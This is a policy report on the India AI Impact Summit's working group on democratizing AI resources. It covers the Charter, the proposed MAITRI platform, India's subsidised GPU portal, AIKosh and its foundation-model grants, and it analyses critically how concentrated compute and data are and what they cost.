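# Democratizing AI Resources: the working group on compute, data and models at India's 2026 AI summit

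## The problem the working group was set up to address

The Working Group on Democratizing AI Resources was one of seven groups that prepared the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Saurabh Garg, the secretary of India's Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation, chaired it, with co-chairs from Kenya and Egypt. Its members included more than 30 countries and several international organisations, according to *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), an interview for the think tank Carnegie India. The group asked how countries with very little computing power, data, AI models or skilled people could get more. It produced the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary and non-binding framework, and proposed MAITRI (Multi-stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure), a platform on which countries would share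 these resources.

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, dealt with the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. Seoul followed in May 2024 with voluntary safety commitments from companies, and Paris in February 2025 added sustainability and access to infrastructure. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a steady move away from safety and towards the spread of AI, to the point that the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety". The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed in New Delhi. The list of signatories published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) includes 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

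The organisers arranged the summit around three "sutras" (Sanskrit for guiding principles): People, Planet and Progress. Under these, IndiaAI's *Background Note* set out seven "chakras", or working groups, on human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience, science, social good and democratizing AI resources.

### Compute, models and public infrastructure

The working group uses "AI resources" to mean compute, datasets, foundation models and skilled people. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Suppliers sell compute by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU working for one hour, so a team that runs 64 GPUs for ten days uses 64 × 240 = 15,360 GPU-hours. Developers need compute to train a model, which means setting its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights)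 from data, and then to run the model for as long as people use it.

A foundation model is a large model that one developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses, such as a chatbot for farmers. Those who adapt it avoid the cost of training a model from scratch. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it, but they need access to computers, and the developer may still keep the training data and code private.

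Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems on which governments and companies build their own services. India's standard examples are Aadhaar, which gives people a digital identity, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts. Garg used to run the authority behind Aadhaar. In the interview with Singh and Garg, the chair described DPI as a stack in which government provides some layers and startups and other private firms build more on top. A payment app can use the UPI layer instead of negotiating a separate link with every bank.

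Digital public goods are open software, data, models or content that others may freely adopt and change. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes them, also holds them to a published standard, which is why Gimpel (2026), in *Democratising AI*, called them an "infrastructure of trust". The Aadhaar identity system serves only India, but MOSIP, an open-source identity platform, is a digital public good that any government can adopt and alter. Ethiopia built its national identity system on MOSIP, according to the session report in Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026).

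### What came before

IndiaAI traced the idea of sharing AI resources back through the G20's AI principles, resolutions of the United Nations and of the Global Partnership on AI, the African Declaration on AI and the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 included commitments to help developing countries build AI capacity. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) recommended connecting the New Delhi results to two newer UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. Current AI, a partnership to fund AI in the public interest, came out of the Paris summit. Its founder, Martin Tisné, was also France's public-interest envoy for that summit and spoke beside Garg in New Delhi, as Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* records.

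IndiaAI judged that efforts to spread AI resources had been "insufficient" and that the gap was still widening. It concluded that the New Delhi summit should produce something more concrete than another statement of principle.

### The case India put to other governments

The fullest statement of the group's reasoning is an issue note of about two pages. It went out as an annex to the Government of India's *Administrative Circular* for the group's first meeting, a 90-minute video call on 6 November 2025. Participants had until 13 November to send written comments.

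The working group was set up to address the concentration of compute, good datasets, advanced models and specialists in a few places. Countries without these resources, above all in the Global South (roughly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), risk missing both the benefits of AI and any part in designing it. IndiaAI had already explained how the two risks are linked: developers who draw on a narrow set of data and users build systems that fit other languages, cultures and economies badly.

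The note then gives richer countries a reason to care, arguing that concentration creates "systemic risks" and that spreading AI resources would make supply chains more resilient. The government did not explain the mechanism, but a plausible one is that when many countries depend on a few suppliers, a single outage, price rise or export ban affects all of them at once. The note also promises larger markets for AI products, less biased models and less "carbon concentration" in existing data-centre clusters. The carbon claim is the weakest, because moving a data centre also moves its emissions, and reduces them only if the new site has cleaner power.

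The government then argued from its own experience that open, interoperable DPI and digital public goods had shown that broad access to basic digital resources lets others build on them at scale. By the same principles, it said, AI resources could become "shared global Public Goods". This is the boldest step in the note and the one with the least argument behind it. The analogy fits datasets and open models much better than it fits compute, because copying software costs almost nothing, whereas a GPU that one team is using is unavailable to others.

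The government closed with three questions for the members:

1. How can international cooperation make AI resources more accessible and affordable, particularly for the Global South?
2. What practical ways are there to pool and share AI infrastructure?
3. What part can development institutions, technology companies and advanced economies play in widening access to foundation models and infrastructure?

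The third question is in effect about who pays, and the note proposed no answer. By February 2026 the government had turned the questions into objectives. Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, listed affordable AI resources as global public goods, international cooperation on distributed infrastructure and open innovation, and support for training and knowledge sharing.

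Garg told Singh that the group did not start from the positions of the leading AI countries. It held consultations and bilateral talks, mostly online, and the most common complaint was about the uneven concentration that the issue note had described. The members had received the note before they first met, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than if they had raised the problem independently.

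### How concentrated AI resources are

The issue note contains no figures, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has since published good ones for compute. Its newest count by country, released on 27 October 2026, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up and includes the chips that China makes for itself. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries.

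In an earlier count, Epoch AI added up the performance of known GPU clusters, which are large groups of GPUs at one site. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%. The difference between that 15% and the 10% in the later count is not evidence that China's share fell, because the earlier count measures clusters at a single date and the later one measures flows of chips over several years. China's figures are also the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, warned that they cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in roughly a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025. These uncertainties don't change the main finding that the United States and China hold the great bulk of the world's AI compute.

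Counting by owner gives a similar result. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimated these shares from chip purchases and cautions that its data miss some owners. The two counts can differ for a country like India. The Press Information Bureau cites Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam and an $8.3 billion Amazon data centre in Maharashtra as investments that strengthen India's AI infrastructure. Chips in those buildings would raise India's share of compute by location and the American companies' share by ownership. Ownership matters more to a government worried about dependence on foreign suppliers, as many in the group were.

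The gap is also unlikely to close by itself. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace puts spending on compute by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026 alone. The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, has ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.1 billion) for five years.

The figures support the first step of India's argument, but they fit its language of North and South less well. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in supercomputing, now play what Epoch calls "marginal roles" in AI clusters. Several of the largest planned clusters on Epoch's list are in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and one is a gigawatt site that the Indian conglomerate Reliance intends to build in Gujarat. The largest gap in compute is between the United States and everybody else, with China a distant second. The poorest countries are surely worst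 off, but these headline shares do not show them separately.

The evidence on data is much thinner. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank opened a summit session on 20 February 2026 by saying that more than 80% of the world's datasets are skewed towards high-income countries and that less than 2% represent sub-Saharan Africa, with almost none left if South Africa is excluded. In the transcript that Digital Watch published, Kim didn't name a study or define a dataset, and the percentages could change a lot depending on whether one counts files, words or bytes. They also seem to conflict with the Press Information Bureau's statement that India hosts nearly 20% of the world's data with 3% of global data centre capacity. If both sets of figures described the same thing, high-income countries and India would together account for practically all of it, leaving almost nothing for China, Indonesia or Brazil,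 so they must be measuring different things.

The direction of Kim's claim is easier to believe than the percentages. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, told the same session that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages. When Masakhane's volunteers began building language tools in 2019 and 2020, they used Jehovah's Witnesses' Bible translations because they had little other text to work with in many African languages.

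### Which resource is scarcest

Faith Waidaka, who builds data centre infrastructure in Africa and moderated that session, asked five panellists for the single biggest barrier to democratizing AI compute, and none of them named chips or data centres. Chair named the work of documenting languages. Kim named the concentration of digitised data in rich countries. Sanjay Jain of the Gates Foundation also chose data, specifically personal records that a model could reach through protected means. Garg chose open models and the skills to use them, arguing that countries might acquire infrastructure over time and might need less of it.

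Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also wanted top-performing open models and said that none yet existed. He proposed federated learning, in which each region trains a copy of a common model on its own data. The data stay in the region, and the partners share only the resulting parameters, which they merge into a single model. Such a model could draw on material that no single company can obtain, and LeCun argued that it would therefore overtake the proprietary ones. A CERN physicist in the audience accepted that the technique works but said that organising it between countries was the harder problem.

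Kim went furthest in questioning the usual order of priorities. Governments readily talk about buying GPUs and building data centres, Kim said, but nobody in Africa can keep such a business running without clear applications that people will pay for. This is consistent with the figures on concentration, but it means that a country could receive a fair share of the world's GPUs and still leave many idle if it lacked the data, models and trained people to use them.

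## India's own programme up to the summit: subsidised GPUs, AIKosh and Indian models

When the summit opened, India had been spending on all four AI resources for almost two years, though mostly on compute. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it through a division called IndiaAI. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament, lists the budget's seven "pillars" and the amount for each.

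| Pillar | Main purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to GPUs | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Money for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for farming, health and other public needs | 689.05 | 6.6% |
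| Datasets Platform | AIKosh | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Research on bias, auditing and other safeguards | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Total | | 10,371.92 | 100% |

Compute gets about 23 times as much funding as the datasets platform, a split that later drew criticism. For skills, the government plans to support 13,500 students, from undergraduates to PhD researchers, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025). ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported 686 fellowships by July 2026, still far from that number.

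### How the compute portal works

Private companies own and run the GPUs offered through the portal, while IndiaAI fixes the price, approves the users and pays part of the bill. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) explains the bidding, and IndiaAI explains the rest on the portal.

1. Cloud and data-centre companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bid becomes the L1 rate for that chip. The lowest bidder joins the panel of suppliers first, and its rivals may join only if they match the price.
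2. A would-be user registers with a government digital login and uploads proof of eligibility, which officials check.
3. The user submits a project proposal with a technical plan, the expected impact and an estimate of the cost. Requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic approval. A committee decides on larger ones once a month.
4. The user must start within 30 days of approval. The government covers up to 40% of the cost, and the user pays the rest to the provider.

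The automatic limit is enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days. A team that wanted 64 GPUs for ten days would need about three times the limit, so it would have to apply to the committee. The committee accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. A team that missed the 25 January deadline would wait until 10 March for a decision.

Researchers, students, startups, small and medium-sized businesses and government bodies may apply, but each group has its own conditions. Startups need official recognition and some experience with AI, according to *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a critique by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, or an equivalent citation record. These rules keep out frivolous requests,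 but they also keep out newcomers, the people wider access is most meant to help. Takshashila argues that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one.

Government bodies have been the largest group of users by number of projects. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 were with government entities, 46 with startups and smaller businesses, 30 with early-stage startups and 27 with academics, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). These counts do not show how much compute each group received.

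### From 10,000 GPUs to 38,000

IndiaAI's original target was 10,000 GPUs. It invited the first bids in August 2024, and 19 companies responded, of which ten passed the technical review. Those ten offered 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train large models. According to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), 14,461 of the GPUs were already running in the bidders' own facilities, so at first the programme mainly gave Indian users cheaper access to chips that were in the country before it began.

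IndiaAI opened a second tender in February 2025, and the government announced the result on 30 May. The tender added 15,916 GPUs and brought the total to 34,333, according to MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). A third tender added 3,850 units, including 1,050 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. The official total is now 38,231 "GPUs", which is the July 2025 count of 34,381 plus the 3,850 new units, so it seems to include the TPUs. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) lists 38,000 GPUs and 1,050 TPUs separately, which probably counts the TPUs twice.

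The totals also count GPUs that companies have agreed to supply, which can be far more than they have installed. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that just over 17,000 GPUs were in place in June 2025, about half the total at the time, and that two of the ten original suppliers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had yet to deploy any. By February 2026 the government had a new target of 100,000 GPUs, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). It was also building a separate, secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for its own strategic uses.

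### What an hour costs

MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), another answer to parliament, gives an average L1 rate of ₹115 per GPU-hour in March 2025 and a government share of 40% of the compute cost. At that rate, the government pays ₹46 per GPU-hour and the user pays ₹69.

Ministers usually quote ₹65 an hour instead. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, gave parliament that average in July 2025, along with a price of ₹92 for an H100, as Lokmat Times (2025) reported. The H100 price matches the second tender, which cut the chip's L1 rate to ₹153, since 60% of that is ₹91.80. By the same arithmetic, ₹65 implies an average L1 rate of about ₹108. Lower bids in the second tender may explain the difference, although Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) still put the average at nearly ₹115 after three rounds.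 At that rate the subsidised price would be about ₹69, and the extra ₹4 an hour hardly matters to users.

The type of chip matters much more. The table gives hourly prices for a single chip without a long-term commitment. The last column shows the May rate minus 40%.

| Chip | Official "market" price, January 2025 | L1 rate, January 2025 | L1 rate, May 2025 | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹110 | ₹64 | ₹58 | ₹35 |
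| Nvidia L4 | ₹221 | ₹50 | ₹45 | ₹27 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | ₹226 | ₹151 | ₹136 | ₹82 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | ₹480 | ₹170 | ₹153 | ₹92 |
| AMD MI300X | ₹378 | ₹210 | ₹168 | ₹101 |
| Nvidia B200 | not offered | not offered | ₹323 | ₹194 |

A team pays about three times the advertised average to train a large model on B200s, but less than half the average to run a small model on L4s.

A user who pays ₹69 an hour pays about a third of the commercial rate or a little less. In February 2025 MeitY put the average L1 discount at 42% before any subsidy, which implies an average market price of about ₹200. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* cites a global price of $2.30 to $3 an hour from the same period, or roughly ₹200 to ₹260.

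Some of the larger official discounts are less reliable. In January 2025 MeitY listed a market price of ₹480 for one H100 SXM but ₹11,208 for a server with eight of them, or ₹1,401 per GPU. A linked server is worth more than eight separate chips, but hardly three times as much, and this inflated market price produces the advertised 88% discount on the server.

### AIKosh and Bhashini

AIKosh, a catalogue of datasets, models and tools from government and private contributors, opened alongside the compute portal in March 2025. By December 2025 it held 5,722 datasets and 251 models from 54 organisations in 20 sectors, according to Jain's *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (2025), a white paper from the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser.

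Contributors keep control over how others use their data, so a developer who finds a dataset in the catalogue may still need the owner's permission to use it. This probably persuades some organisations to list data they would otherwise keep private, but a dataset shared on these terms is not a digital public good, because others can't freely adopt and change it.

The catalogue grew from 367 datasets in May 2025 to more than 9,500 by 15 February 2026, with about 3,800 of them added after the December count. MeitY had always planned to bring in data from existing government platforms, and such fast growth suggests that AIKosh is mostly gathering old collections in one place. That makes data easier to find, but it doesn't fill the gaps in language data that speakers at the summit described.

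There is less evidence on the quality of AIKosh's datasets. Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India's AI Ambitions* reports that AIKosh scores them, but a score is useful only if the underlying data is sound. In a chapter of *Democratising AI*, Gaurav Sharma described India's public datasets as fragmented and in need of updating, and said AI developers need them in machine-readable form. Sharma was writing about government data in general, which supplies much of AIKosh.

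Use of AIKosh was modest in its first nine months. The Press Information Bureau reported 385,000 visits, 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025. That is an average of between four and five downloads per catalogue item, though many of the datasets had been available for only a few months.

The state of Telangana has tried a different design, a data exchange that lets organisations share datasets without moving the raw data into a central store. The target is to have 2,000 datasets ready for AI by 2030.

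Bhashini, the government's language programme, does more to create new data. It started in July 2022, before the IndiaAI Mission, and collects text and speech in Indian languages. It also hosts more than 350 models for tasks such as translation, speech recognition and reading printed text. Jain said it covered more than 17 languages, while the Press Information Bureau said 20. A small developer can use these models to add speech to a farming or railway app without first recording thousands of hours of audio.

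### The foundation-model scheme

MeitY invited proposals for Indian foundation models on 30 January 2025. Applicants had to train on Indian datasets. Assessors judged each team's ability, its technical and data strategy, its timetable, the likely uses of the model, compliance with data-protection law and the budget. They considered proposals in the order they arrived, and 506 had arrived by the end of April.

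The government chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, on 26 April 2025, and announced three more winners on 30 May. Eight others followed in September, including BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and a laboratory of the IT company Tech Mahindra. That made twelve teams by the summit. By July 2026 the government had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones.

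Of the first four winners, Sarvam and Soket AI each proposed a general model with 120 billion parameters, Sarvam's for public services and Soket's for sectors such as defence, health care and education. Gnani AI planned a 14-billion-parameter voice model, and Gan AI planned a 70-billion-parameter model that turns text into speech.

Sarvam received the most compute, 4,096 H100s from the provider Yotta. The bill was ₹246.71 crore, of which the government's subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI*. At the first tender's six-month rate of ₹139 per GPU-hour, the full bill would cover about 180 days' use of all 4,096 GPUs. Outlook Business put the subsidies for all users at about ₹111.85 crore at the time. If that total includes Sarvam's subsidy, Sarvam accounted for 88% of it. Its share has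 probably fallen since, because IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* page lists a total subsidy of about ₹1,326 crore.

Accounts differ on how much of model builders' compute bill the state covers. Inc42's sources said 100%, compared with 40% for other users. Jain said up to 25%, with 40% of the support given as grants and 60% in exchange for equity in the company. Sarvam's subsidy was 40% of its bill. These figures would mostly fit together if the state paid the whole bill, 40% as a grant and 60% in return for shares, but that would not explain Jain's 25%.

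### Which models others can use

A subsidised model widens access only if people outside the company can use it on reasonable terms. In its announcements, MeitY described the planned Sarvam and Soket models as open source, but not Gnani's or Gan's. It named no licence for any of the four, and its call for proposals did not settle who would own the results. The Takshashila Institution also found that users of the compute portal do not have to share the models or datasets they produce. Public access to the subsidised work therefore depends largely on what each developer promises.

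Sarvam's plan for a 120-billion-parameter model led to two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen launched its system in June 2025 as a government-funded model for text, speech and images in 22 Indian languages. One of its early releases, Param-1, had about 2.9 billion parameters and covered only English and Hindi, according to Outlook Business.

Size also affects access, because anyone who downloads a model needs enough memory to run it. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, Param-1 takes up about 6 gigabytes and fits on a good home computer. Sarvam's smaller model needs 60 gigabytes, which fits on one H100. Its larger model needs 210 gigabytes, or at least three H100s. At the subsidised rate of ₹92 an hour each, those three would cost about ₹24 lakh a year to run continuously. A hospital chain could afford that, but a village cooperative would need someone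 else to host the model.

### The government's reasoning

Jain's white paper gives the fullest official explanation of these schemes, although the Principal Scientific Adviser's office does not treat it as formal policy. Jain shared the working group's concern about the concentration of AI resources and extended it to India itself, where a few large firms and cities hold most of them. If compute, data and models were shared, a university or a startup in a smaller city could use them without owning or being near them. Jain pointed to the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers a common portal to computers and data at many institutions.

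Jain counted subsidised compute clouds among digital public goods, which stretches the term, since compute can't be copied like software. Jain was more careful about digital public infrastructure, proposing modest shared layers that the government would build in stages. Directories, common descriptions of datasets and standard rules for access would come first, and systems for exchanging compute between providers would come later. Jain thought state-owned infrastructure would not be enough on its own, and that a badly designed access layer could create new bottlenecks and shut out smaller institutions.

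The Takshashila Institution thinks the compute portal already has this problem. Fewer than half of its GPUs were in use just before the summit, which the institution blames on slow approvals, fixed quotas and the lack of standard open interfaces. It recommends vouchers that users could spend with any compliant cloud provider, on condition that they publish the resulting models and datasets. Vouchers would probably be faster, and the condition would turn some of the subsidy into resources that others could use.

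Vouchers could also cost users more, because most of the portal's saving comes from the tender rather than the subsidy. At MeitY's January 2025 prices for an H100, a user with a 40% voucher would pay ₹288 an hour at the market rate, compared with ₹102 through the portal. To match the portal's price, a voucher scheme would need to keep the negotiated rates or spend far more public money.

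## The Charter and the MAITRI platform, November 2025 to February 2026

The working group had just over three months between its first video call and the summit. Besides holding official meetings, Garg and colleagues consulted academics, civil society groups and international organisations. Singh and Garg report that those consulted raised the concentration of compute, as the issue note had, along with poor access to good data and dependence on foreign platforms. The Carnegie Endowment reported on a separate 2025 dialogue intended to supply ideas for the working groups' first drafts.

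In a speech on 20 February 2026, which Digital Watch transcribed, Garg said that most countries wanted "agency in AI" as well as access to it. Garg used "agency" to mean having AI systems that reflect each country's priorities, languages and social conditions. For example, a health ministry with access could buy a foreign chatbot for its clinics, but it would need agency to add a local language or correct the model when it gave bad advice.

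### What governments agreed to

In the New Delhi Declaration of 19 February, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments said the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI aims to widen access to the basic resources for building AI, encourage innovation that suits local needs, and make AI ecosystems more resilient. They added that this should respect national laws. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026) reports a fuller explanation of the Charter's title by two IndiaAI officials, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, who argued that wider access to compute, data and ways of deploying AI would turn developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers".

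The notes to Singh and Garg's interview describe the Charter as "adopted" in the Declaration, which overstates its legal weight. The signatories only "take note of" it as a voluntary and non-binding framework. In UN usage, that phrase implies neither approval nor disapproval. The summit was not a UN meeting, but diplomats know the convention, and the signatories used more supportive language elsewhere, such as saying that a set of principles on resilient and efficient AI "would guide us".

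A government can therefore endorse the Declaration and ignore the Charter without breaking any promise. The Declaration specifies no funding amount, deadline or way of checking progress on AI resources. It also does not mention MAITRI, so the platform has even less formal backing than the Charter.

The weak wording probably helped to attract signatories. Business Today (2026) counted 86 countries on 21 February, and the foreign ministry's list later reached 92 endorsers. It includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. All 27 EU members endorsed the Declaration, but only 12 African countries did, not including Nigeria or South Africa, although Africa has some of the most to gain.

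### What MAITRI would provide

MAITRI, whose name means "friendship" in Hindi, is the more practical of the two outputs. Garg said the group's discussions had produced six pillars for future work: compute, capability, collaboration, connectivity, compliance and context. Compute meant affordable, reliable GPUs outside the few places that now have most of them. For capability, Garg proposed joint research, shared standards and learning from one another to close the skills gap. Rules had to be strict enough to build trust but flexible enough for different societies. Open-source, modular software would let countries adapt AI without becoming dependent on a supplier.

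Garg described MAITRI as a digital public good that countries could "adopt, customize, and build upon", choosing the parts that suited them. One government might use it to publish datasets that its laws allow researchers to share, and another might list open-source models or offer time on its GPUs. Garg limited the aim to research and innovation, so that only "portions of AI" would become a global public good.

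This leaves open who would pay, who would supply the GPUs and who would decide which users get them. Andrew Sweet of the Rockefeller Foundation, who moderated the session, asked Garg whether India would ration compute or price it differently for public-interest work. Garg preferred "intelligent prioritization" to rationing. But when people want more GPU-hours than a pool has, prioritizing some users is a form of rationing because others have to wait. India's portal sets these priorities through a committee that answers to one government, while MAITRI would need a procedure that many governments accept.

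In *Compute as Power*, a reflection on a Duke University event about sharing compute, Connerly (2026) writes that a compute pool needs rules on membership, contributions, the formula for allocating time, priorities, transparency and disputes. Without clear rules, the largest contributors could control the allocation. A country that used MAITRI to escape dependence on an American cloud company could also end up dependent on India.

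Garg suggested that governments, philanthropies and companies should work together on funding, but gave no amounts. They could pay for time on existing clouds or install GPUs in the countries that need them. Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power*, favour installing GPUs. They estimate that $1 million of cloud credits would give ten startups five hours a day on an Nvidia A100 for two years, while the same money spent on installed GPUs would give 15 startups ten hours a day for at least five years, which is at least 7.5 times as many hours in total.

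Tsado and Lee's comparison depends on a very high cloud price of about $27 an hour. MeitY's "market" price for an A100 in January 2025 was ₹226, or about $2.60, and at that price the credits would buy more hours than the installed GPUs would provide. Tsado and Lee may have meant a server with several A100s, in which case the installed GPUs could still provide more hours. Their stronger argument for local GPUs is that the people who install and run a cluster learn skills that cloud users don't.

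### How far the DPI comparison holds

India's confidence in MAITRI comes from its success with digital public infrastructure. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* also calls India's payment system a credible model for sharing AI resources such as datasets, models and APIs, which let one program send requests to another. Gaurav Sharma's *Democratising AI* quotes a similar list of open datasets, reusable toolkits and open models from a G20 task force under India's presidency in 2023, and neither list includes GPUs.

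Economists call a good "rival" if one person's use leaves less for others. Only some of the things MAITRI might share are rival.

| Resource | What happens when another country uses it | What the DPI comparison supports |
|---|---|---|
| Software and standards | It makes a copy at almost no cost | Sharing them freely |
| Datasets | It makes a copy, if the owner and the law allow | Sharing, with permissions |
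| Open-weight models | It copies the weights, but needs compute to run them | Sharing the weights |
| Models reached through an API | Every request takes up GPU time | A common way to connect |
| GPU-hours | Nobody else can use those hours | A common system for finding and booking them |
| Skilled people | Experts can teach only so many students at once | Sharing course materials |

The comparison with UPI still has some value for compute. UPI helps people transfer money but doesn't supply it. MAITRI could similarly help a researcher find an available GPU, check the price and book it, without adding to the number of GPUs. The Indian group People+ai has already tried this through Open Cloud Compute, an open network of compute providers described in UNDP's *AI for Sustainable Development*.

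Such a network would be most useful for sharing idle GPU time. Unused GPU-hours cannot be stored, so a chip's owner can give them away for little more than the cost of electricity. But the recipients have the lowest priority. Tsado and Lee say that African researchers on donated cloud credits rarely get newer GPUs and typically wait until users in the donor country have stopped work.

Free copying also depends on developers continuing to publish their models, since MAITRI can distribute open models but can't make companies release them. Gimpel and Taneja (2026), of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, were pleased by the interest in openness at the summit, but they pointed to data from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, that suggest a "collapse in transparency" in AI development.

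### Sharing compute across borders

Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, told Garg's session that sharing compute between India and Indonesia would not work. Seow said the countries were 10,000 kilometres apart and estimated the delay at 50 to 100 milliseconds. Delhi and Jakarta are only about 5,000 kilometres apart, but the delay estimate is reasonable for a round trip.

A delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter for most purposes. A researcher training a model sends the data and code to a distant cluster and collects the result days later. Live use is more sensitive, but the delay still matters little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer. It would be a problem for controlling a machine, and perhaps noticeable in a spoken conversation.

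Seow's objection is much stronger against splitting one training run between the two countries. GPUs that train a model together normally combine their results after every step, often every few seconds. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the size of Sarvam's smaller one, each exchange could involve about 60 gigabytes. Sending that over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 48 seconds, so the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting, more because of the connection's limited capacity than its delay.

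The federated training that LeCun proposed at another session that day avoids much of this, because the partners exchange parameters less often. If each site trained its own copy for an hour between exchanges, the 48 seconds would add just over 1% to the training time. Digital Watch lists groups in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea that already build language models and could work together. But every partner needs enough GPUs to train a copy of the model, so federated training helps countries that lack data more than it helps those that lack compute.

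Data-location rules are a more serious obstacle than distance. Seow said that Indonesia requires some data to stay in the country, which is one reason companies are building data centres there. Federated training fits such rules, although a model's parameters can sometimes reveal parts of its training data. A foreign cluster may still be acceptable for work on public text or weather records.

Seow preferred to pool demand, so that startups and charities in several countries could negotiate jointly with cloud companies and philanthropies could pay part of the bill. India's experience supports this, since its tenders cut the average price by 42% before any subsidy. A joint tender also seems easier to organise than a shared cluster, because each country could keep its own rules on who gets the compute.

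### How much compute Africa needs

Shikoh Gitau, who founded the Kenyan technology company Qhala, wanted countries to name a number instead of asking for "more GPUs". Gitau's figure for training and research in Africa was 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, or 7.5 million over three years.

The request for 2.5 million GPU-hours is surprisingly small. About 285 GPUs running constantly would supply that in a year, and India's pool of 38,000 GPUs, fully used, would supply it in less than three days. At the average L1 rate of ₹115 an hour, it would cost about ₹29 crore, or roughly $3 million. Gitau said that UNDP in Italy had offered 1.5 million hours, and that the African technology company Cassava was installing 2,000 GPUs. Cassava's GPUs alone could provide 17.5 million hours a year, seven times the stated need.

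Gitau's estimate is very probably too low, since it would otherwise mean that Africa's compute problem is nearly solved. India approved about 17.7 million GPU-hours for Sarvam alone, also seven times Gitau's figure for the whole continent. The estimate must therefore cover mainly small models and research, and it leaves out the compute needed to run models for the public. Gitau's own examples in megawatts imply far greater needs. Gitau suggested that Burundi might need 50 megawatts, enough for about 33,000 GPUs if each uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling.

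The estimate of current supply looks weaker still. Gitau said that Africa has only 5% of the GPU hours it needs, or 125,000 a year, which about 14 GPUs running constantly would provide. According to *Africa's AI moment* (Tsado and Miller, 2025), the Tunisian company InstaDeep bought an Nvidia DGX system in 2018, and the country's leading incubator later shared a similar one among eight startups. If each system had eight GPUs, as a standard DGX server did at the time, the two running constantly could have provided more than 125,000 hours a year.

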